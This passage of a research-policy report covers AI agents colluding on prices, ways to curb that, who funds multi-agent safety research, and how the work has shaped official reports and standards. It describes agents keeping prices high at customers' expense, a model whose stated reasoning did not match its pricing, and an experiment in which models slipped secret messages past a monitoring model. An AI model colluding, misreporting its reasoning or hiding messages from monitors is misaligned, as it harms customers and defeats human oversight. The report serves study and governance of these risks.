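More direct evidence supports limiting what agents reveal to each other as a way to reduce collusion. In the DeepSeek experiments, prices rose 7 percent instead of 22 when one agent had less access to its rival's past prices, because an agent can't reliably punish a price cut it can't see. Keppo and colleagues connect this to the US government's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. That case focused on competitors sharing data.

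But openness also supports cooperation that people want. Two agents that can't check each other's orders will find it harder to trust each other, and customers need to see prices to compare them. A regulator could stop sellers from pooling private data, but it could hardly hide a price posted on a public website. In their joint call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners ask for research on what to reveal to which agents, so this was still an open problem in 2026.

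The third remedy is to choose which skills and dispositions to train. Making agents short-sighted eliminated collusion in the DeepSeek experiments, but it would also ruin cooperation that depends on patience. Instructions are more selective, and Keppo and colleagues report that agents built on GPT-5-mini were sensitive to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. However, a seller has little reason to give such instructions, because if A's agent refuses to keep prices high, both sellers will earn $22.2 a week instead of $33.7. Laws or marketplace rules will probably have to require them.

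Reading the agents' reasoning would not be enough to enforce such a rule. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model openly reported its intention to cooperate, but its stated reasoning did not match how it set prices. The model whose stated reasoning best matched its pricing still charged more than the competitive price.

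Agents that can send each other messages may also be able to send hidden ones. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024) in which one model tried to pass a secret to another in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded 26 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 percent, both without special training for the task. Hidden messages also matter outside markets, wherever one AI system is meant to check another. Rewording the messages might destroy the hidden content, but Hammond and colleagues note that watermarks, which work similarly, have survived rewording surprisingly well.

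### Measuring wanted and unwanted cooperation together

A test that measures only cooperation can't show whether an intervention is safe. Researchers would need pairs of games with identical payoffs for the agents, where cooperation harms an outsider in only one game. The purchasing agents' two games, honest ordering and low bidding, form such a pair. The rates in this table are invented.

| Change to the agents | Both order honestly | Both bid low, at the supplier's expense |
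|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| More patience | 80% | 80% |
| General distrust of other agents | 10% | 10% |
| Concern for outsiders | 80% | 40% |

Only the last change has the effect researchers in the field want, though more patience would look successful from the middle column alone, and distrust from the right-hand column alone.

Showing that collusion has not increased takes far more data than showing that cooperation has increased. If agents collude in 40 of 100 runs both before and after a change meant to improve cooperation, the true rate of collusion could still have risen by about 14 percentage points. To rule out a rise of more than 3 points, researchers would need roughly 2,000 runs before the change and 2,000 after.

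They would also have to check that they are measuring collusion rather than mistakes. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) concerns sellers that fit a wrong model of demand and then choose the best price under it. This can raise prices even when no seller retaliates against a rival's price cut. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, would help distinguish collusion from mistakes. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, since hiding rivals' prices would not affect a seller that already ignores them.

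High overall scores can also mislead. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a contest meant to test cooperation between AI agents and found that the top entries tended to do best in scenarios that required no cooperative skill. The paired games reduce this problem because each agent faces the same choices and payoffs in both games of a pair.

A further round should tell the agents to collude if they can. Agents that normally avoid harming the supplier but form a cartel when asked are less inclined to collude but just as able to, and any company could undo the improvement with a one-sentence instruction. The researchers should also leave the supplier's loss out of the instructions and put it in records the agents have to look up, because a real pricing agent will rarely be told who gets hurt.

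## Who paid for the work, and would companies have done it anyway

Showing that a change to agents hasn't increased collusion can take thousands of runs, which need funding. AI companies fund their own safety research. The other programs described so far have depended on a few charities and public bodies, and the largest early donations came from one Swiss nonprofit.

### One donor, three names

The Center on Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit, committed $15 million to the new Cooperative AI Foundation in 2021. The donor became Polaris Ventures in 2022 and is now Macroscopic Ventures, so the foundation's original website and its 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, give different names for it.

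Macroscopic Ventures gave away about $30 million in 2025, according to a reference entry about it on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. It has also funded the Center on Long-Term Risk, and it invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds. Some of the money for multi-agent safety research may therefore come from the growth of Anthropic, which sells AI agents.

Some people have held roles at several of these organisations. Jesse Clifton, the Center on Long-Term Risk's former executive director, is a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also lists him as a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic. Allan Dafoe, another trustee, works at Google DeepMind and is president of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

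The table shows the main published sums and a selection of the foundation's grants.

| Funder | Recipient | Sum | Years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macroscopic Ventures | Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million | From 2021 | Founding the charity |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Conitzer's laboratory, Carnegie Mellon | $3 million | From 2021 | Setting up the laboratory |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Conitzer's laboratory, Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | 2021–25 | Setting up the laboratory |
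| Cooperative AI Foundation | Foerster's laboratory, Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–23 | Its first postdoctoral researcher |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | University of Bonn | €172,000 | 2023–25 | How large groups learn to cooperate |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | University of Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–25 | Negotiation by language models |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Stanford University | $500,000 | 2024–25 | How people judge helping and hindering |
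| Cooperative AI Foundation | University of Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–26 | Measuring cooperation |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | University of Washington | $293,574 | 2024–26 | Norms among self-interested agents |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–26 | How models acquire goals such as spite |
| Open Philanthropy | Centre for the Governance of AI | $441,613 | 2025 | Building the field of AI governance |
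| Five joint funders | Researchers worldwide | Up to $10 million | From 2026 | Safety of agents with different principals |

The $3 million for Conitzer's laboratory, dated September 2021 on the EA Forum, was six times the foundation's own grant to the lab. The Open Philanthropy grant wasn't specifically for research on agents, so it is unclear how much, if any, supported Alan Chan's work on agent IDs. The table omits the budget of Scaling Trust, the British program on contracts between agents, because ARIA's *Funded projects* lists its funding as open without giving a total.

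### When good proposals were scarcer than money

In December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation listed 12 grants, from £10,000 for a project at University College London to $500,000. In July 2025 it added five more and said four others were still to be published. The 17 published grants total roughly $3.7 million, equal to a quarter of the founding commitment. This total excludes fellowships, events and salaries.

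In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation couldn't find enough projects to fund. *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, by Cecilia Tilli, reports that three awards that year came to about £660,000, less than half of the grant budget. A large majority of the proposals were outside the foundation's scope, and it had accepted none without conditions or revisions. Tilli's remedy was to name specific research areas, ask for short outlines before full proposals, and offer early-career researchers up to £100,000.

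Competition for the Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowships has increased. The foundation chose 16 students from 150 applicants for its first cohort, according to *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025). *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for a cohort of 14. It calls this a 35 percent rise, but an increase from 150 to 240 is 60 percent, so the foundation must have counted the first year's applications in two different ways, though both counts show an increase.

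The next fellowship will pay for much less. Each fellow will receive $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, along with small equipment grants, but no tuition or living stipend. In *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, the Cooperative AI Foundation answers a question about whether it covers those costs with "Not this year" and gives no reason. The foundation may be saving money, or it may want to help more students who already have a salary from elsewhere. Either way, students without other funding will no longer be able to start a doctorate in the subject with the fellowship alone.

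The foundation has also begun looking for funders beyond its first donor. Its job advertisement for a chief executive listed "building a diversified funding base" as one of the duties. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) named Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the UK AI Security Institute, as chief executive. She was to start in October 2026.

The Center on Long-Term Risk works with smaller sums, and asked donors for $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. It wanted to hire one to three researchers for its work on personas, a strategy researcher and a community coordinator, to pay for computing, and to keep 12 months of reserves. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technologies, supported the center's unpublished research on spite. The center gave no figure for the Foresight grant. The Cooperative AI Foundation's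 grant was for a project led by Mia Taylor, who left the center in August 2025, a month after the foundation announced the grant.

In its *Request for Proposals*, the Foresight Institute seeks work on preventing collusion, on agents that look for agreements every party prefers, and on helping groups coordinate.

### The call of June 2026

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA announced up to $10 million for research on agents that act for different principals, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of scientific research, runs the application process. The maximum is nearly three times the value of the 17 grants described above, so a shortage of good proposals could be a problem again, as it was in 2024.

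Applicants could request up to $300,000 for an exploratory project, or $300,000 to $1 million for a more ambitious one, over one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at $1 million each or 33 exploratory ones at $300,000 each. Universities and other nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply. Companies could join a project but not lead it, and independent researchers needed a nonprofit to manage their award.

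The funders divided the research into four areas.

| Area | Examples of what the funders want |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Virtual marketplaces and workflows that cross several organisations, which other researchers can reuse |
| The science of agent networks | Ways to predict when a growing group will gain a new ability or become unstable |
| Agent infrastructure | Stress tests of existing systems for identity, reputation and commitments |
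| Oversight and control | Tools that detect hidden messages or trace a failure back through a chain of agents |

They put testbeds first because results in the other three areas are hard to compare without realistic, shared environments. The budget may be too small for the most realistic testbeds. In the earlier example, an experiment with a thousand advanced agents cost $3 million, three times the largest award.

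The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists ten kinds of work the foundation won't fund. The foundation excludes work on making a single agent safe, work on making one agent more cooperative without testing what happens in a group, and methods that need one operator in charge of every agent. It also won't pay for commercial products, capability research with a safety analysis added afterwards, or ordinary identity and reputation systems that ignore how easily agents can be copied. It excludes simple games unless researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. The remaining exclusions are AI that helps people cooperate with one another, work with no technical element, and technical remedies for unequal access to agents or the concentration of power.

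Some of the Cooperative AI Foundation's own grants would probably fail these tests. It gave Harvard researchers $213,707 to study AI support for human negotiators in humanitarian crises, and it paid the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for a study meant partly to inform diplomats. The foundation can still fund such work separately, but anyone who wants part of the larger sum has a reason to propose something else.

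The funders judge proposals by eight criteria. Six are usual for research grants: fit with the agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, expertise and cost. For the seventh, "philanthropic fit", they consider why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. The eighth lets the funder paying for a project add its own conditions to the award.

Schmidt Sciences limits overheads to 10 percent on projects it funds and normally releases the money one year at a time. Yearly payments let it stop funding a project that isn't progressing, but they make it harder for grant recipients to offer a researcher a two-year job. Schmidt Sciences says it can pay for several years in advance where a university's rules require it.

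Applications closed in August and the funders promised decisions in autumn 2026. In October, the Cooperative AI Foundation had still not announced any awards on its blog.

### How much is $10 million?

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems act as intended, has more than three times the maximum funding for the June call. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £27 million and announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The £27 million is about $34 million at the exchange rate in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

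The two funds divide only roughly into single-agent and multi-agent research. The Alignment Project also covers economics and game theory, so some of its projects may help with interactions between agents. The funds also share backers. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists both Schmidt Sciences and ARIA among the Alignment Project's supporters. Still, the difference in size suggests that multi-agent safety remained the smaller priority in 2026, even for funders who took it seriously.

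The funds also treat company money differently. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and says its contribution doesn't influence how the institute selects projects. In the June call, Google DeepMind is one of the funders that consider applications jointly. Its researchers know what companies are already building, which helps in judging whether a proposal is needed. But the company may more easily see the value of research that supports its own products.

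### Which problems would companies solve?

The test of philanthropic fit requires applicants to identify "a clear market, coordination, or incentive failure". The Cooperative AI Foundation has long applied a similar test, asking whether work is likely to happen anyway. This was easy to answer in 2021, because companies had few agents to protect. By 2026 they were selling agents and had commercial reasons to protect them against theft, deception and blame for bad deals.

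Companies are quickest to pay for security when they would otherwise bear the loss, which is probably why payment security is ahead of other multi-agent safety work. The Google and Visa protocols described earlier didn't need charitable funding, because a merchant or payment company that accepts a fraudulent order may have to cover the loss.

Companies will also pay for some things they share. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation as a common home for agent infrastructure. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reported that 97 companies had signed up at the first opportunity. This brought membership to 146, including companies in cloud computing, payments, telecoms and security (Salivio, 2026, *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair*). But common standards make every member's product more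 useful, so joining is better evidence that companies want compatible agents than that they want safe ones.

A made-up example shows where this kind of cooperation stops. Forty companies run agents in the same market, and attacks that spread between the agents cost each company $100,000 a year. A shared warning system would prevent the attacks for $2 million a year, half the companies' combined losses. No company would buy it alone, since it would spend $2 million to save $100,000. If all 40 joined a trade body and split the bill, each would pay $50,000 and come out $50,000 ahead. Each would save more if the other 39 paid, but membership fees and rules can discourage this. If one company instead suffered 60 percent of the losses, the system would save it $2.4 million a year, so it might build the system itself.

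Now suppose the warning system detects price-fixing instead. It still costs $2 million and prevents $4 million of harm, but the harm falls on customers, and the companies would lose the extra profit they make from fixing prices. A trade body of sellers has no reason to build it, however well its members cooperate. The customers would gain, but there may be millions of them, each with only a few dollars at stake.

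| Problem | Who loses | Would companies pay to solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes a payment its user never approved | Customer, merchant or payment company | Yes, and they have begun to |
| An attack spreads between companies' agents | Every connected company | Probably, through a trade body or one dominant company |
| No shared test of how rivals' agents interact | Anyone who relies on the agents | Perhaps, though each would worry about trade secrets and bad results |
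| A user can't take an agent's reputation to another platform | Users and smaller platforms | Rarely, because the leading platform gains from keeping them |
| Sellers' agents keep prices high | Customers | No, unless the law makes it costly |

Existing protocols roughly fit this pattern. They mainly help the buyer and seller in a single sale, and do much less for anyone who needs to see across many deals, such as the venues in the Northfield example. Outside of payments, few of the agents in the AI Agent Index had even basic identification. DeepMind's researchers also found gaps in existing agent protocols, although they judged the protocols against requirements they had set themselves.

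The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners cite no study for their claim that protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent tend to put usefulness ahead of security. The claim is still fairly believable, because Google had little to gain from criticising its own protocol.

A sceptic could reply that these gaps are temporary. Companies often fix a problem only after it has harmed them. OpenAI, for example, started training its agents to distrust instructions from strangers after the Hugging Face incident. As agents handle more money, insurers and large customers will probably demand better protection, and grants may only pay for work that companies would have done a year or two later.

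A year or two could still matter, because a weakness is easier to fix when ten companies use a protocol than when ten thousand do. The slow repair of internet routing, described earlier, is the best precedent for the funders' worry. This doesn't justify every early grant. The case is strongest when the companies that could fix a problem don't bear the losses it causes, and weakest for bugs that their own customers will soon complain about.

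Philanthropic fit also conflicts with the funders' preference for strengthening existing protocols over designing new ones, because the companies behind successful protocols have the money and a motive to secure them. A grant for a routine security audit of Agent2Agent could save Google an expense. A better project would test whether agents can use the protocol to form a cartel, or whether users can take an agent's record to a competitor, since Google has less reason to pay for either test.

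Funders could check their judgement by keeping a list of, say, 40 good proposals that they rejected only for lack of money. After two years, they could count how many of the problems companies had solved and made the solutions public. If companies had done this for ten, about a quarter of the work that looked neglected would have happened anyway. This record would be more useful than applicants' own explanations, because applicants have an incentive to claim that companies won't do the work.

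### How the funders' interests shape the research

Macroscopic Ventures lists conflict among the existential risks it wants to reduce, and the work the Cooperative AI Foundation supports reflects that concern. The foundation tells fellowship applicants that the most important cooperation failures occur when agents have different objectives, and that work on agents with a common goal is much less likely to score highly. This may be the right priority, but a donor more interested in everyday failures might have chosen miscoordination between agents with a shared goal, which is easier to find in today's products.

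The June call reflects the influence of newer partners. Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation are funding it, and its organisers say it was inspired by a publication from each. Its emphasis on realistic agents should produce results that companies can use. The call is less suitable for the mathematics of safe Pareto improvements, which concerns AIs that don't exist yet, so the Center on Long-Term Risk will probably still need donors who care about distant dangers.

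The foundation's expert advisers also come from a small circle. Three of the seven (Conitzer, Foerster and Natasha Jaques) lead projects it has funded, and others work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. This makes proposals more likely to succeed if they resemble what these researchers already do. It is not evidence of favouritism, because the best-qualified advisers in a new field are often the obvious people to fund. In 2024 outside advisers made the final recommendations to the trustees. Tilli gave that responsibility to the foundation's staff for 2025, mainly because the advisers had other priorities and were not directly accountable for the decisions.

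The most important omission from the call may be the concentration of power. DeepMind's own researchers have warned that better agents could widen inequality and that powerful people could capture an agent market. The funders call this a distinct agenda, and limiting a $10 million program is reasonable. But a company that might run such a market is helping to choose the projects, and researchers will need funding from elsewhere to study whether it should be allowed to run one.

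## What influence the programs have had

By late 2026, ideas from these programs had reached research agendas, international reports and government guidance. It is much harder to show that they changed what governments required or what companies tested. A citation shows only that a writer knew about a paper and found it relevant. A paper has had a practical effect if somebody changed a rule, a test or a product and wouldn't have done so without it.

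A citation alone may not show how much a paper influenced a decision. Suppose an online marketplace starts to require agent IDs and cites Alan Chan's papers in its announcement. If the marketplace's payment company was already insisting on IDs, the papers may have affected the design but not the decision, whereas if nobody else was asking for IDs, the papers probably mattered much more.

### Research agendas

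The programs have succeeded most clearly in shaping what other researchers plan to study. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, which came out of a May 2026 meeting with participants from 13 countries, has a separate section on trustworthy multi-agent interaction. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that teams of agents serving one user need safe delegation and reliable communication, while agents with different principals need to cooperate without letting hostile agents exploit them. They warn that developers don't currently train language-model agents to deal strategically with competitors, and that nobody has yet adapted the methods that worked for simpler learning agents.

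The Consensus borrows ideas from the programs as well as citing them. Its main multi-agent risks are miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which are the Cooperative AI Foundation's three failure modes. Its section on agent infrastructure uses Chan's three functions (attribution, interaction and response), and a passage on institutions adapts Google DeepMind's term "distributional AGI safety". This borrowing is better evidence of influence than a citation, because people who came to the subject independently would probably have divided it up differently.

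Ten of the 11 works cited in the section on multi-agent interaction have at least one author from the groups described earlier, and Tan Zhi Xuan, who contributed to the Consensus, co-wrote the other. This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the field is so small that anyone who covers it has to cite these people. The programs may therefore explain what the section contains better than why it exists, since Bengio and colleagues introduce the subject by pointing to products, such as coding tools that use subagents, and trading agents that deal with other people's agents.

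The Consensus also does not treat multi-agent safety as a top priority. Its executive summary names three research priorities as critical after the past year's developments: misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and AI that resists testing or control. A companion report on managing the risks of agents lists multi-agent stability as one of ten principles and describes it as among the least mature.

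The June 2026 funding call seems to have more directly influenced Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), a three-day contest starting on 6 November 2026. Its four tracks, from sandboxes and testbeds to oversight and control, match the call's four research areas in the same order, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The contest may have taken its categories from the call, but the reason for holding it was probably the Hugging Face incident. Apart Research opens its invitation with the incident and connects every track to it. For example, the infrastructure track is partly about giving agents lasting identities, and one investigation of the incident counted 7,905 names for about 1,200 agents, which kept renaming themselves.

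The contest is also small, with $4,000 in prizes worldwide and another $4,000 for attendees in Los Angeles. Apart Research was already interested in the subject, having helped produce case studies for the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report. Whether the entrants keep working on multi-agent safety afterwards matters more.

### A small place in the main international assessment

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit asked for a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts and published it in February 2026.

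The report has no section devoted to multi-agent risk. Its 52-page chapter on risks has eight sections, on subjects including cyberattacks, loss of control and the labour market. None of the seven key developments the report lists since January 2025 is about interactions between agents.

Other documents take only a general point from it. The Singapore companion report cites it for the point that errors can spread and grow as agents interact. In the Australian framework on multi-agent systems, Reid and colleagues cite it for a similar point and note that the second edition covers agents in much more depth than the first. Errors can spread just as easily within one company's team of agents, so this point doesn't depend on the programs' more distinctive argument about agents with different principals.

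The section on loss of control is mostly about individual AI systems. Its questions are whether a system could undermine human control, whether it would tend to do so, and whether its surroundings would let it cause serious harm. Other agents are relevant mainly to the last question, since permission to communicate with other systems can raise the risk. DeepMind's patchwork hypothesis fits this approach poorly, because a network might have a dangerous ability that none of its members has.

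The same section lists using AI systems to oversee other AI systems as a promising line of research, although the film-review experiment by Hammond and colleagues had given a reason for caution. People from the programs are among the report's listed reviewers, but the programs' main concerns had little effect on its structure. That may change in the next edition, since the Hugging Face incident happened five months after this one appeared.

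### Advice to governments

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution at a 2026 conference in Paris. It recommends action in five areas:

- agent IDs and registries of models, so that investigators can trace harm;
- tests of how agents behave with other systems, including tests for conflict and collusion;
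- continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do;
- reporting of incidents before they spread;
- liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behavior.

Readers of Chan's papers or the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report would find the first four familiar. The memo also draws lessons from financial markets, self-driving cars and the law. When the foundation announced the memo on 2 September 2026, it named no government or company that had agreed to follow it.

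The announcement also gives no figure for the thresholds in the memo's title, and a good threshold would be hard to set. Safety rules for single systems can apply once a model reaches a certain level of ability. With many agents, the danger may depend on the size of a group that has no single owner. If a regulator required extra tests from any company running more than 1,000 agents in one marketplace, twenty companies with 600 agents each would be exempt, although the marketplace would contain 12,000 agents. A threshold for the whole marketplace would cover them, but somebody would have to count the agents and decide who pays for the tests.

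Evidence of official interest is firmer in Australia, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute to write their framework. The framework, published in August 2026, is a follow-up to an earlier report on multi-agent systems, and its cover carries the name of Australia's AI Safety Institute.

The framework does not commit the Australian government to anything and makes no policy recommendations. It identifies who could act on each risk and describes the gaps where nobody can. This could help officials decide whether to intervene, but the framework is evidence only that the department wanted to understand the problem.

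### Standards for agent identity

Governments have done more on agent identity. The table lists some of the work that Bengio and colleagues collect in the Singapore companion report.

| Body | Work on agents | Form |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Treats threats from multiple agents as a separate kind of security risk | Request for information, with technical reports planned |
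| US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | Asks how identification, authentication and authorisation should apply to agents | Paper on adopting agent identity |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certification | Implementation guidance |
| China's information technology standards committee | Identifiers, registration and credentials for agents | National standards in development |
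| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | Wants organisations to track each agent and establish who is accountable for it | Model framework |
| Cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US | Warn of unexpected behavior and cascading failures among agents | Joint guidance |

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. None of the work in the table is a law, but standards can become hard to avoid once large customers demand them.

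It is unclear how much of this work Chan influenced. Identification, authentication and authorisation are standard terms in computer security, and companies needed ways to recognise and authorise software long before language-model agents existed. The Chinese standards would give separate identifiers to an agent's software package and to each running instance. Chan's proposal relies on the same distinction, but it is also common in ordinary software engineering.

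The Chinese lookup platform might also be less useful than Chan's IDs. In the Northfield example, the venue could use it to find the developer of the assistant that booked twelve halls. But the details it would hold, as Bengio and colleagues describe them, would not identify the sub-agent that made the booking or link the twelve bookings.

The case for influence is somewhat stronger for Tobin South and his co-authors, who proposed delegation tokens that prove who authorised an agent. The companion report describes a draft technical standard, which keeps an agent's identity separate from its user's, as building on this kind of work. But the draft's design may instead have come from existing login technology, which South's proposal was also meant to extend.

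Independent work by officials can support the programs' concerns while reducing the credit the programs deserve. A research report from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists these dangers for groups of agents: false information that spreads from one agent to the next, conflicts that end in deadlock, and overloaded resources. Of these, only conflict is also one of the Cooperative AI Foundation's three failure modes. If the committee did not draw on the foundation's work, its list is evidence that the problem is real, because people with different interests noticed it too.

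### What developers test

Companies have adopted several controls on how agents interact, but most of those they describe apply to agents they run themselves. According to Bengio and colleagues, Amazon Web Services measures how well agents communicate and hand over tasks. Anthropic's service for managed agents limits how far agents can delegate and how many can run at once, and keeps subagents' working information separate. Tencent Cloud runs each agent on its own operating system kernel, so a failure in one sandbox can't spread to others on the same machine.

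Microsoft has come closer to the programs' main concern. It tested large-scale interactions between agents and found risks that arise only in networks, such as malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent and false information that grows as agents repeat it. These risks can also arise between agents with different owners. But the companion report describes no test in which rival developers let their agents bargain or compete.

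Commercial secrecy is one obstacle, as Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025, but it can be overcome. Anthropic used its auditing tool, Petri, in a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI. In Petri, an auditing agent probes a model through realistic tasks, and other models score the results. A similar exercise could pair one company's buying agent with another's selling agent in a simulated market, although each company would learn something about how its rival's agent bargains.

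System cards contain little of this kind. One of the two examples Anderson found, the simulation of competing businesses, does test agents with opposing goals. But a single tester sets up the simulation, so it can't show what happens when two companies give their agents conflicting instructions and neither can see the other's.

The system cards that the companion report cites are about other problems. The report uses OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex to illustrate sandboxing, and those for OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to discuss human supervision. Developers may still test agents from different principals privately, but outsiders can't credit the programs for unpublished work.

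Companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks from more capable models, have changed little in this respect either. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues. The Singapore companion report finds that most general frameworks for managing AI risk give limited coverage to the particular problems of agents. It describes one partial exception, a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI that calls for agent identification and for ways to reverse agents' actions when coordination fails. Both measures resemble Chan's proposals, but banks and software companies had ways to undo mistakes before he wrote.

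Developers have made the most progress on agent identity. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, Google Cloud ties each agent's credentials to the environment where it runs so that a thief can't use them elsewhere, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol lets an agent carry proof that it is acting for a user. These measures match what Chan and South wanted. They also protect the companies' customers, which gave the companies a commercial reason to introduce them.

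OpenAI began training its agents to resist instructions from strangers only after the Hugging Face incident. This is the best-documented change in how a developer trains its agents. Earlier research on how harmful instructions spread may have helped OpenAI choose this remedy, but it had not been enough to prompt the change.

### The same people in several roles

Several people who work on multi-agent safety also helped write or review the official reports. The table shows some of them. A dash means the published lists give no role.

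| Person | Role in multi-agent work | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Chan | Designed agent IDs and co-wrote the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report | Informal reviewer | Contributor |
| Stephen Casper | Led the first AI Agent Index | Writer | Lead writer |
| Ben Bucknall | Co-wrote *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* | Chapter lead | Contributor |
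| Vincent Conitzer | Runs a laboratory that the foundation funds, and advises the foundation | Senior adviser | – |
| Allan Dafoe | Trustee of the foundation | Informal reviewer | – |
| Lewis Hammond | Research director of the foundation | Informal reviewer | – |
| Patricia Paskov | Commented on the foundation's governance memo | Writer | – |
| Elham Tabassi | Commented on the foundation's governance memo | – | Contributor |

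The official reports are also closely linked. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee, and the Consensus draws many of its research proposals from the report. The Gradient Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI were among the safety report's reviewers. One of the Consensus's three lead writers came from Concordia AI, whose framework the Consensus cites several times.

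The foundation's governance memo shows the same pattern. The nine people the foundation thanks for contributions and comments on drafts include Paskov, Tabassi, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind (who co-wrote two of the papers on agent markets and traps) and Zhijing Jin (who co-wrote GovSim).

The access these connections provide is a form of influence, and it may be the most effective one the programs have. The connections are not evidence of misconduct. Governments that want advice on a new subject have to ask the few people who know it, and informal reviewers don't decide what a report contains. Chan was one of more than 100 contributors to the Consensus, so he could hardly have put his ideas into it against the others' wishes.

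The number of documents that warn about interactions between AI agents overstates the number of independent judgements. The International AI Safety Report warns that these interactions bring further risks. The Singapore companion report and the Australian framework both cite that warning, and the framework presents it as part of an international scientific consensus. A reader may count three separate endorsements, although the second and third rely partly on the first.

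The Australian framework is more independent in other ways. None of the 14 people its authors thank for feedback or advice is named as a writer, adviser or reviewer of the International AI Safety Report or as a contributor to the Consensus. Ten of them helped by describing how companies use agents. People like these have to make agents work and don't depend on grants for multi-agent safety, so their interest is better evidence that the subject matters outside the field.

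NIST's consultation on agent security could provide a clearer test of the programs' influence. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others sent in responses, so outsiders can compare what the companies asked for with what NIST publishes. If NIST's guidance covers only measures companies already wanted, such as sandboxes and limits on agents' permissions, it will be hard to credit the programs. The programs would be a much more likely source if the guidance also called for tests of collusion between rival companies' agents and no company had asked for them.
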